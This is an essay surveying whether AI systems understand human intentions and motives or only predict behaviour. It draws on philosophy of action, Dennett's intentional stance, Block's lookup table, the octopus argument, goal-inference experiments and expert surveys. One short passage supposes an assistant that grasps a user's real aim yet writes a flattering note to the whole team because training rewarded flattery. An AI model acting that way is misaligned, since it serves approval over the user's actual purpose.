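# Can machines understand human intentions and motives, or only predict what people will probably do?

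## Intention, motive and behaviour, and how experts divide

People explain each other's actions by what the person wanted, believed and was trying to do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine can do this too. The disagreement has intensified with language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and please users. These systems often describe a person's reasons fluently and predict correctly what the person will do. Some researchers take this as a sign that the systems understand why people act. Others think the systems only predict what people will probably do, and that their descriptions of people's reasons are also predictions. The philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists in this debate do not always mean the same things by "intention", "motive" and "understand".

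### Ana's offer

At a team meeting, a colleague mentions a report due on Friday, and Ana offers in front of everyone to review it. She may want to help, or she may want the team to see her helping. Either motive would lead her to make the offer, so an onlooker can't tell from it which one she has. If the colleague had asked her privately, a wish to help would still have given her a reason to say yes, but a wish to be seen helping would have given her very little.

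Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana has an 80% chance of offering to help in the meeting whichever motive she has, and that an onlooker starts with even odds between the two motives. Under Bayes' rule, the onlooker multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the ratio is 80 to 80, so her offer leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that in private she has an 80% chance of saying yes if she wants to help and a 10% chance if she wants to be seen helping. A private yes multiplies the odds by eight, so the onlooker should then be about 89% confident that she wants to help. Someone who only has to forecast what Ana does in meetings can therefore ignore her motives, but ignoring them when forecasting her reply to the private message leads to an estimate of 45%, which is 35 percentage points off whichever motive she has.

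Ana's behaviour is what she says and does, in this case the offer. Behaviour prediction means assigning probabilities to what she will say or do next. Her intention is what she is trying to do as part of a plan she is committed to, in this case to review the report before Friday. Her motive is the desire, need or value that explains why she has that intention. She may be unaware of her motive.

These definitions borrow from three works of twentieth-century philosophy. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), proposed that an action is intentional when the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question applies to Ana's reading of the report if she can answer that she wants to find the errors before the client does. It does not apply to her clicking her pen all through the meeting if she had not noticed she was doing it. Michael Bratman, in *Intention,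 Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that an intention adds commitment to a plan to a desire. Once Ana intends to review the report, she has to work out when, she turns down a lunch that would clash with it, and she does not reconsider every hour whether to do it. Wanting to review it would not commit her to any of this.

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is more relevant to motive. Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Ana may want to help and also want the team to notice. On Davidson's account, saying that she offered because she wanted to help is a causal claim, since otherwise it is hard to see what distinguishes the reason she acted on from another reason she happened to have. Anscombe had resisted treating reasons as causes, and philosophers still disagree about whether they are. If Davidson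 is right, there is a fact about which desire caused the offer, and a statement about Ana's motive usually implies something about what she would have done without that motive.

Intention and motive are not always easy to separate. If Ana waited for the meeting so that her manager would hear the offer, then being heard was part of her plan and so part of what she intended. Her motive would then be the reason she wanted to be heard, perhaps a need for status in the team.

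### Theory of mind and language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict action. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, traces the term to a 1978 paper by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have this ability. They chose the word "theory" because nobody observes mental states directly; people suppose that they exist and derive predictions from them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that cognitive scientists use the term both for the fact that people go from an observed action, A, to a mental state, M, that would account for it, and for the particular computation, f, by which they do so. On the classic account of f, people have a rough theory of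 how mental states produce actions and use it to reason back from the action to the mental state. On rival accounts, they simulate the other person's decision with their own decision-making, or read mental states fairly directly off visible features. A machine could therefore give the same answer about Ana as a person would but compute it differently, so whether it "has" theory of mind depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

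Language models learn whatever they learn about intentions and motives indirectly. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, described the first stage of training on WBUR's *Brainwaves*, a radio series about the brain. Developers give the system a stretch of text and train it to predict the next word, using a vast number of books and web pages over weeks or months. In her example, the text is "this morning for breakfast, I ate", and the system should rate a bowl of oatmeal as very probable and a pile of children's blocks as very improbable. Developers then train the system on conversations, so that it replies to people and avoids toxic or biased answers. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the first stage, nobody has to tell the system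 why a given person acted, but the text it learns to predict includes many sentences in which people state their own motives or guess at other people's. Predicting such text well may require some internal representation of what people want, or surface regularities may be enough. Much of the dispute is about which of these happens.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether a machine can forecast behaviour is the easiest of the three questions to test. A system that has the minutes of Ana's last fifty meetings can estimate how likely she is to offer help at the next one, and someone can then check whether she did.

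A further question is whether the system represents the reasons behind the behaviour. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test right. The other uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², which leaves out air friction, and gets 76% right. A scientist who thinks that performance constitutes understanding, wholly or in part, will say that the table understands falling objects better. A scientist who thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding will favour the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time, which the table at best leaves implicit. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these views. They classify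 accounts of understanding as "ability based", where understanding depends on what a system can do, "model based", where it depends on what the system has inside, or a mixture of the two.

The minutes of Ana's meetings are like the table. They support good forecasts as long as the meetings go on as before, but they contain nothing about private messages. Chen and colleagues also cite the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that understanding how something works means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. What Ana would have done without an audience is one such question. Correct answers to this and many similar questions would be much stronger evidence that a system represents her reasons than correct predictions about meetings alone. But answering such questions is still behaviour. A defender of the ability-based account can say that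 understanding requires nothing more, and a critic can reply that a large enough table would also give the correct answers.

A machine may represent a person's reasons accurately without acting on them. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to help her with the review, and she really wants the report to improve. The assistant could represent this correctly and still write a flattering note to the whole team, because its training has made flattering notes more likely.

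The verb "internalise" hides this gap because it can mean either representing someone's intention accurately or adopting it as a guide to one's own action. A confidence trickster has a very accurate picture of what his victim is trying to do, but doesn't want the victim to succeed. An eager new assistant may have adopted Ana's intention wholeheartedly but misunderstood what it was. Evidence that a system has internalised an intention in one sense is therefore weak evidence that it has done so in the other.

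### How experts divide

No known poll asks experts whether machines can understand people's intentions or motives. The closest evidence is about language and intelligence, and it needs careful interpretation.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports survey responses from 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Each had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. One item stated that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents had expected a close split, guessing on average that 49% would agree. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also learned from images,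 sensor readings or similar data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding, so some respondents apparently believed that a model could learn to understand language from text but that text-only tests could not establish that it had.

That result is now dated, and it was never a very firm measurement. About 5% of those eligible responded. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because, they argued, any definition would have begged the question for someone. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, so the even split may partly reflect who answered.

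In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from a wider range of fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science. Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems built on language models are intelligent. Yet when respondents ticked the abilities that current systems lack, only 36% ticked language understanding, and Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is shaky because the earlier question was about what some model might one day do, while the later one was about what systems such as ChatGPT lacked at the time. Respondents who left a box empty also did not necessarily think that current systems had that ability. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT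 has no body. The result therefore does not show that the other 64% think language models understand language.

About 77% of the senior researchers whom Højer and colleagues surveyed denied that current systems are intelligent, while about 56% of students said that they are. Respondents whose goal was to build intelligent technology were more likely than others to think that it already exists. And 62% believed that there is no adequate test of intelligence, which leaves them without an agreed way to settle the question. Both surveys predate the systems in use in late 2026, and opinion may have changed.

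The most recent evidence comes from a much smaller group. In September 2026 the magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts about whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a short commentary on the interviews, reports that the five mostly treat machine and human intelligence as fundamentally different. One of them, the linguist Emily Bender, locates the difference in the way people attach meaning to words. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, disagrees with the majority and thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. He suspects that the majority cannot say what makes the difference because nobody knows how people attach meaning to words either. Mitchell's position in her WBUR conversation was closer to the panel's. She said that people do predict words, but that a lot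 more goes on in their brains. Five interviewees and a commentator are too few to show how common any of these opinions is, but informed people were still giving opposite answers in the autumn of 2026.

All of this evidence bears only indirectly on Ana's case. Chen and colleagues warn that understanding a programming language could be different from understanding a person. The same caution applies to polls about language and intelligence, since a researcher might believe that a model understands English but not why Ana spoke up.

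Experts disagree partly because they are answering different questions. According to the survey article *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns stems from older disagreements about what language and cognition are. Hu and colleagues find that researchers who credit language models with theory of mind mostly rely on answers that match people's, while those who deny it mostly doubt that the models compute those answers the way people do. Both groups could be right. But defining terms would not settle the whole disagreement, because people also differ over what would count as evidence of a motive and whether anyone, human or machine, could have such evidence.

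Experts hold four views, and one person can consistently hold more than one of them. The first is that understanding people just means predicting them well enough, in changed circumstances as well as familiar ones. Opponents hold the second view, that a machine can forecast Ana's offer without grasping what she is trying to do. Bender has defended this position by arguing that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. The third view is that behaviour cannot reveal what people want, to a machine or to anyone else, because the same conduct fits several combinations of wants, beliefs and mistakes. The fourth is that people are themselves mistaken about their motives, sometimes because they deceive themselves, so Ana could sincerely answer the question "why?" and be wrong.

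## The view that predicting people well enough means understanding them

If someone can tell what a friend will do in almost any situation, it would be odd to say that they do not understand her. Some researchers and philosophers think the same standard should apply to machines. Suppose a system can predict what Ana will do in a wide range of situations by treating her as a person with wants and beliefs. On this view, the system could not have missed anything about what she wants.

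### The intentional stance

The best-known philosophical basis for the view comes from Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do its job, as most people do to predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, Ana has heard about the Friday deadline, knows that she is free on Thursday and wants the client to be happy, so she will probably offer to review the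 report.

Dennett claims that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. He does not think an investigator must also find a separate item inside the head for each belief. Whether the strategy works on a given person is an objective matter, though only someone who adopts it will notice that it works.

One worry is that this view counts too many things as having beliefs. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. He answers that everyone already knew it would not move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Attributing them to people adds a great deal, and there is often no other practical way to predict what people will do.

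A harder case came from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motion of particles, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. Dennett replies that they would still be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed that all these different movements are ways of ordering the shares.

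Dennett's imagined Martians forecast human behavior perfectly, yet he thinks they lack something. For him, accurate prediction counts as understanding people only if it comes from treating them as agents who want and believe things.

Dennett was writing about what it takes to have beliefs, so applying his account to a machine that studies people requires a further step. If Ana's wish for credit just is a pattern in what she does and would do, then a system that captures the whole pattern has captured the wish. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that a motive is a particular cause of the action will want to know more than the pattern. Dennett accepts that where people seem to deceive themselves or to hold contradictory beliefs, the strategy gives no stable answer, and there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. He thought that radically different interpretations of a person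 that work equally well were possible in principle but negligible in practice, which defenders of the third view would dispute.

### The argument from text prediction

Dennett's account does not explain how a machine that learns only to predict text would come to treat people as agents. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, proposed an answer in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...".

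He reasoned that to compress the statistics of text, a system must pick up on whatever in the world produces them. Those statistics come from people, who have thoughts, feelings, ideas and characteristic ways of doing things. "All of those could be deduced from next-token prediction," he said. He did not list people's aims separately, but the argument applies to them too. For example, the training text might include an email in which Ana returns a report with her comments and then writes "I'm copying in". The next word is more likely to be the name of the analyst who produced the figures if she wants the report to improve, and her manager's name if she wants credit. Earlier sentences in the email may contain clues to which she wants. A system that uses those clues will on average give the right name a higher probability, so training pushes the system to use them.

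Sutskever also concluded that such a system should be able to make a decent guess about what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. No record of that person's behaviour exists, so the system would have to combine what it has learned about how people's characteristics affect what they do.

This view is weakest on how well a system must predict people before it counts as understanding them. Sutskever may be right that nearly perfect prediction of text requires a model of the people who wrote it. But training improves prediction by any available means, including learning simple word patterns. If most office emails that contain "I'm copying in" continue with a manager's name, a system can predict the next words quite well by learning that pattern alone. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect training to favour representing people's aims once simpler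 patterns no longer improve prediction, but it cannot establish that any particular system has reached that point.

### Goal inference

Cognitive scientists have turned something close to the intentional stance into a calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat understanding an action as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do, while an observer starts with what someone did and works out the goal. This is goal inference, and it uses Bayes' rule:

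P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given their actions. P(goal) is the probability of that goal before the actions are observed, and P(actions | goal) is the probability of those actions if the person has that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal under consideration and then scales the results to add up to one. All of these probabilities depend on the surroundings.

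Baker and colleagues derive P(actions | goal), the probability of a person's actions given their goal, from the assumption that people plan roughly rationally, rather than from a long record of people with known goals. They assume that every step takes effort and that a person tends to choose steps that reach the goal with little effort, but sometimes chooses worse ones. An observer who makes this assumption can interpret an action that is new to them.

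To test whether people reason this way, they showed 16 participants a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. At various points along the dot's path, the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid and the dot went around it, participants thought A and B about equally likely. When there was a gap and the dot still went around, they thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot moved the same way in both cases, but participants also took into account the route it could have taken.

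The best of the goal-inference models had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another experiment, participants saw the whole path before judging what the goal had been at an earlier point, and the correlation was 0.95. A crude rule, which took the goal to be whatever the dot had most recently moved towards, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. For most of these paths, then, an observer did not need a model of planning to reach the same judgments as people.

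The mazes involved goals but no false beliefs. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added false beliefs with a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck nearby. He walks past it to look at a parking spot behind the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had believed that the Mexican truck would be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model reaches the same conclusion by computing which combination of desires and beliefs would make that walk sensible.

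Over 73 such scenarios, the model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A method that judged directly from the direction of movement, without modeling the student's mind, scored 0.62 for desires but nearly matched the model on beliefs, at 0.77. A version of the main model that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict people's judgments about his beliefs at all. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only the student's path and judged which food carts stood where. The movement-based method scored 0.61 there, against the main model's 0.91.

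All these experiments use other people's judgments as the standard. The dots and the student had no minds, so nobody could be right or wrong about them. A high correlation supports the claim that goal inference captures how people understand simple actions, and so that a machine running the same calculation would be doing something similar, but it does not show that people judge each other correctly. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are more rational than they are. They also left out five scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, although real people sometimes act that way.

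The same method extends to social goals like Ana's. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues modelled how people judge whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. The model assumes that the agent acts roughly rationally, given its surroundings and its beliefs about the other agents. It matched people's judgments better than a simpler model that used only perceptual cues.

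### What Ana's offer implies about a private one

Goal inference can also be used to predict what someone will do. The observer calculates how likely a new action is under each possible goal, then averages these likelihoods, weighting each by the current probability of that goal.

Suppose an observer who knows Ana slightly gives a 0.7 probability to her wanting to help and 0.3 to her wanting credit. In the earlier example, she was equally likely to make a public offer under either motive. More realistically, the audience matters, so let the chance of a public offer be 0.3 if she wants to help and 0.8 if she wants credit. The probability that she wants to help and makes the offer is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability that she wants credit and makes the offer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If she makes the offer, the probability that she wants credit is therefore 0.24/(0.21 + 0.24), or about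 0.53.

Suppose that the chance of Ana offering in private is 0.9 if she wants to help and 0.2 if she wants credit. Before the meeting, the observer's forecast of a private offer was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. After the meeting, it is 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.2, or about 0.53. Ana's offer at the meeting should therefore make the observer think she is less likely to offer in private.

If her motive stays the same and she makes further offers at later meetings, the two forecasts move further apart:

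| Public offers seen | Probability that she wants credit | Forecast of an offer at the next meeting | Forecast of a private offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The minutes of the meetings are enough to fill in the third column but not the fourth. A predictor that had seen only public offers, and assumed that people who offer help keep offering it, would revise its forecast for private settings in the wrong direction. The observer can fill in the fourth column without ever having seen Ana in private, because the figures of 0.9 and 0.2 come from considering whether someone with each motive would find an evening's work worthwhile without an audience.

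The result can be right only if the list of motives includes the real one. If Ana offers because she is afraid of her manager, neither column is right. Other motives might also explain the same offers equally well.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued against behaviourism about intelligence, the doctrine that being intelligent is a matter of how a system behaves or would behave. He treated Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, as an influential version of this doctrine.

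Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example relies on the fact that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in a fixed time. Programmers could in principle write a sensible reply for every point in every one of those conversations and store the replies in a table. The machine would only look up what has been typed so far and print the stored reply. It could discuss Ana as well as any psychologist, yet few people would say that it understood her.

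Block's table is a stronger objection to the prediction view than the table of falling objects in the previous section, which contained only past observations. Block's table also contains replies to questions about what Ana would do in private or with a different manager, so a defender of the prediction view cannot answer him just by asking for forecasts about unfamiliar situations.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the person typing has only 1,000 sensible options at each turn, and the conversation lasts 20 turns. That gives 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett makes the general point, without mentioning Block, that widening the range of what a system can handle by ten per cent tends to make it more complex by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite and compact, he argues, so they must represent the world economically.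 Any machine that could answer such a wide range of questions about people would have to do the same by exploiting regularities, and what people want is among the most useful regularities in their behaviour.

This reply is persuasive about real machines, but it does not refute Block. He was arguing about what intelligence is, and for that purpose an imaginary machine is a fair example even if nobody could build it. Anyone who makes the reply also accepts part of his point, because they are using behaviour as evidence of something inside the system. Hanoch Ben-Yami tries to avoid this concession in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine is not intelligent but thinks that its linguistic behaviour already shows this. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites romantic lines that someone else is whispering to him. The comparison is apt, but the lines sound the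 same whoever composed them, so it supports his view only if the origin of the words counts as part of the behaviour.

Block's objection therefore seems to refute the claim that predicting people is the same as understanding them, but it doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that a system of feasible size would have to represent what people want in order to predict them in a wide range of new situations.

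### Prediction when circumstances change

Baker and colleagues directly tested prediction in a new situation in their third maze experiment. The 23 participants watched a dot travel to its goal. In some conditions, it started from several different points and made a detour through the same spot each time. Participants then judged which of two routes it would take from a starting point they had not seen it use. When the detours were consistent, they inferred that the dot meant to visit that spot and expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgments. The crude rule about the latest movement had almost tied with goal inference in the first experiment, but here its correlation was only 0.54, even after the researchers adapted it to the task.

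However, representing goals was not enough to predict well from a new starting point. The model also had to represent the right kinds of possible goals. The model that had performed best in the earlier experiments also scored 0.54, because it treated each detour as a change of goal and predicted more changes. A model in which the dot could have only a single fixed goal scored −0.03.

The prediction view therefore needs predictions that stay accurate when circumstances change, particularly when the change affects what each possible motive would lead the person to do. Removing Ana's audience is such a change, but moving the meeting from Monday to Tuesday probably isn't. Dennett similarly says that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, since so little connects it to room temperature in particular, whereas a system with a rich picture of its surroundings will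 respond appropriately when someone moves it somewhere new.

It is harder to tell when circumstances have really changed for a language model. If its training text includes thousands of stories about people who volunteer in public and make excuses in private, it could give the right forecast for Ana by reproducing the usual pattern of such stories. A convincing test would have to combine motives and situations in ways that the training text is unlikely to contain. Sutskever's argument depends on this sort of generalisation, but in a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is consistent with his earlier argument, which was about systems that predict well enough, but it suggests he did not think those models predicted that well.

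## The view that machines predict behaviour without grasping intention

If a system could predict what people do in new situations as well as their friends can, many defenders of the prediction view would say that it understood people. Their opponents would say that it still lacked something, but they disagree about what. Some think it would lack a connection between words and the world. Others think it would lack the knowledge people have of their own actions, a life shared with other people, or goals of its own. These are separate arguments, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

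### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument is about language. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between an expression and the communicative intents that speakers can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. Suppose Ana tells her colleague, "I'm free on Thursday". She may be offering to review a report or suggesting lunch. He combines the conventional meaning of her words with his knowledge of the situation and his guesses about her state of mind, and concludes that she is offering help. Communicative intents are things people are trying to do by speaking, so a system that cannot recover them misses some human intentions.

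Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send after similar messages. A may find this sensible, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A. She asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus cannot help.

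Bender and Koller argue that meaning links words to things outside language, and that a record of words alone, however long, contains too little information about those links for anyone to learn them. They draw an analogy with a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but given no information about what any program does when it runs. If someone then asked the system to run a program, it would have no way to determine what the output should be.

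The octopus story derives from John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Searle allowed that the answers could be flawless, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus's answers to reveal its lack of understanding. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models answer such questions much more sensibly, so the story has not held up well as a forecast about AI systems. It is less clear that this refutes the argument, because by "language model" Bender and Koller meant a system trained only to predict text, and developers now train these systems on much else, including images and people's ratings of their answers.

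Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and need not refer to objects. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. For example, a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps that existed only online, people would still recognise them as stamps. Like Sutskever, Piantadosi and Hill think that text contains evidence about whatever produced it, in this case people's concepts. They compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

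Their reply works better for motives than for coconuts. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but nobody can pick out a wish for credit by looking at it either. A wish for credit is defined by how it relates to other things, such as who hears the offer and how Ana would feel if her manager thanked someone else. People write about these relations constantly. But a system would have to learn more than that "credit" and "praise" turn up in similar places. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inferences. In Ana's case, that means inferring that someone who offers help for credit is less likely to offer it in private. Piantadosi and Hill concede that even models trained on images as well as text lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words, although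 they were writing about the models of 2022.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that one pattern of relations can fit very different things. In logic, a statement of the form "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. An electrical gate that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high has the same structure, but it doesn't mean "and". So a system could use the word exactly as people do without meaning anything by it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a possible answer from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that already uses his name. Language models learn from that community's writing, so they may inherit the reference in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that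 a speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models have no such intentions, partly because a model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or sport. That is true of the code that enters the network, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that these models learn to represent words in light of the words around them. Later layers can therefore represent a "bat" in a cave differently from a "bat" on a cricket pitch. This makes that part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case weak, although their point about "and" still needs an answer.

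Newer systems learn from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that photographs, or records of whether a message had its intended effect, could let a system learn some meaning. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a system's internal states to the world, and that training on human feedback may create this connection even in a system that handles only text. They add that the connection would probably not be enough for understanding.

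If the octopus argument is sound, a system that learns from text alone cannot, in principle, understand. The argument does not apply to systems that have other sources of information, as the leading systems of 2026 do.

### Readers who supply the mind

Bender has since paid more attention to the islander who was fooled. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that readers consider what the writer knows and believes, and ask what that person must have been trying to convey, rather than simply extracting a meaning from the words. To make sense of language, she writes, "we have to imagine a mind behind the text". Readers do this automatically, so they do it with chatbots as well, and chatbots' use of "I" encourages it.

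ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, had the same effect with far simpler means. It mostly turned its users' statements into questions, as some psychotherapists do. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, expected anyone who saw its rules to realise that it understood nothing. Yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

If Bender is right, Ana should give little weight to her impression that an AI assistant has understood why she offered to help, since a much cruder program could have given her a similar impression. But readers also imagine a mind behind a friend's letter, and they are right to. People would see a mind in a chatbot whether or not it had one, so their tendency to see one doesn't prove that it has none. To argue that chatbots have no mind, Bender relies on her further claim that today's chatbots, though more complex than ELIZA, still only manipulate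 linguistic form. Piantadosi and Hill would dispute that this is all they do, and the claim is harder to defend for systems that also process images and carry out tasks.

### The shopper and the detective

Even a machine that knew what all of Ana's words referred to would have to learn about her by observing her. But according to Anscombe, people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. Ana does not have to watch her hands to find out that she is correcting a table. She may also know without looking that her leg jerked as she was falling asleep, but this is not knowledge of an intention, and she does not know without observation why her leg moved.

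The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes Anscombe's best-known illustration, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but if there is a mismatch with the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. Similarly, when Ana says "I'm going to review the report tonight", she is stating an intention, not forecasting her evening from her habits. If she watches a film instead, the mistake lies in what she did.

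A machine that predicts Ana's behaviour is like Anscombe's detective, who lists what the shopper buys. The conclusion that the machine does not grasp Ana's intention needs the further premise that grasping an intention means knowing it as the shopper knows his own. That premise is not Anscombe's, and she was not writing about machines.

The argument would also imply that people cannot understand each other. Ana's colleague has only the detective's kind of knowledge about her, so if the premise were true, he could not grasp her intentions either. Anscombe thought that people identify each other's intentions all the time. As *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains, she observed that when someone asks what a person is doing, the answer will usually be a list of intentional actions. A colleague who sees Ana at her desk with a pen will say that she is reviewing the report, and is unlikely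 to mention the angle of her elbow. Philosophers also dispute Anscombe's claim about the shopper. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, reports that it has met with scepticism and charges of confusion, and defends it by stressing the practical knowledge that people have as agents.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to dismiss. People carry out plans, like the shopper, as well as observing what others do, like the detective. Perhaps only someone who has carried out their own intentions can really have the concept they apply to others. This would count against a system that only makes forecasts. Its implications are less clear for AI agents, which are AI systems connected to tools such as email and calendars so that they can carry out tasks. If an agent plans to book a room for Friday and finds that the booking has failed, it will normally try again rather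 than cross the room off its plan. To that extent, its plan works like the shopper's list. But many agents keep track of a task by rereading their own notes, whereas Ana does not need to check her diary to know that she is reviewing the report.

The argument from self-knowledge therefore does not rule out machine understanding in principle. At most, it rules out understanding in machines that observe but never act, and only if understanding an intention requires having had one.

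### Interaction and shared needs

The shopper and the detective never speak to each other. Second-person accounts hold that this makes them a poor model of how people understand one another, because people do so chiefly by interacting. The philosopher Daniel Hutto, in *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008), argues that children learn what it is to act for a reason by sharing stories about people's reasons with the adults who look after them. The psychiatrist Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues, in *Toward a second-person neuroscience* (2013), argue that understanding someone while interacting and emotionally engaging with them differs fundamentally from understanding someone while only observing them. Ana's colleague, for example, can thank her, see whether she looks pleased or embarrassed, and ask if she really has the time.

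Research on how children learn language gives these accounts some support. Bender and Koller cite a report of Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German. They also cite a study of toddlers aged 18 to 20 months, who learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Children's language learning seems to depend on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. However, language models acquired fluent German from text without joint attention, so machines may not need everything that children need. Whether they can also grasp people's intentions without it is disputed.

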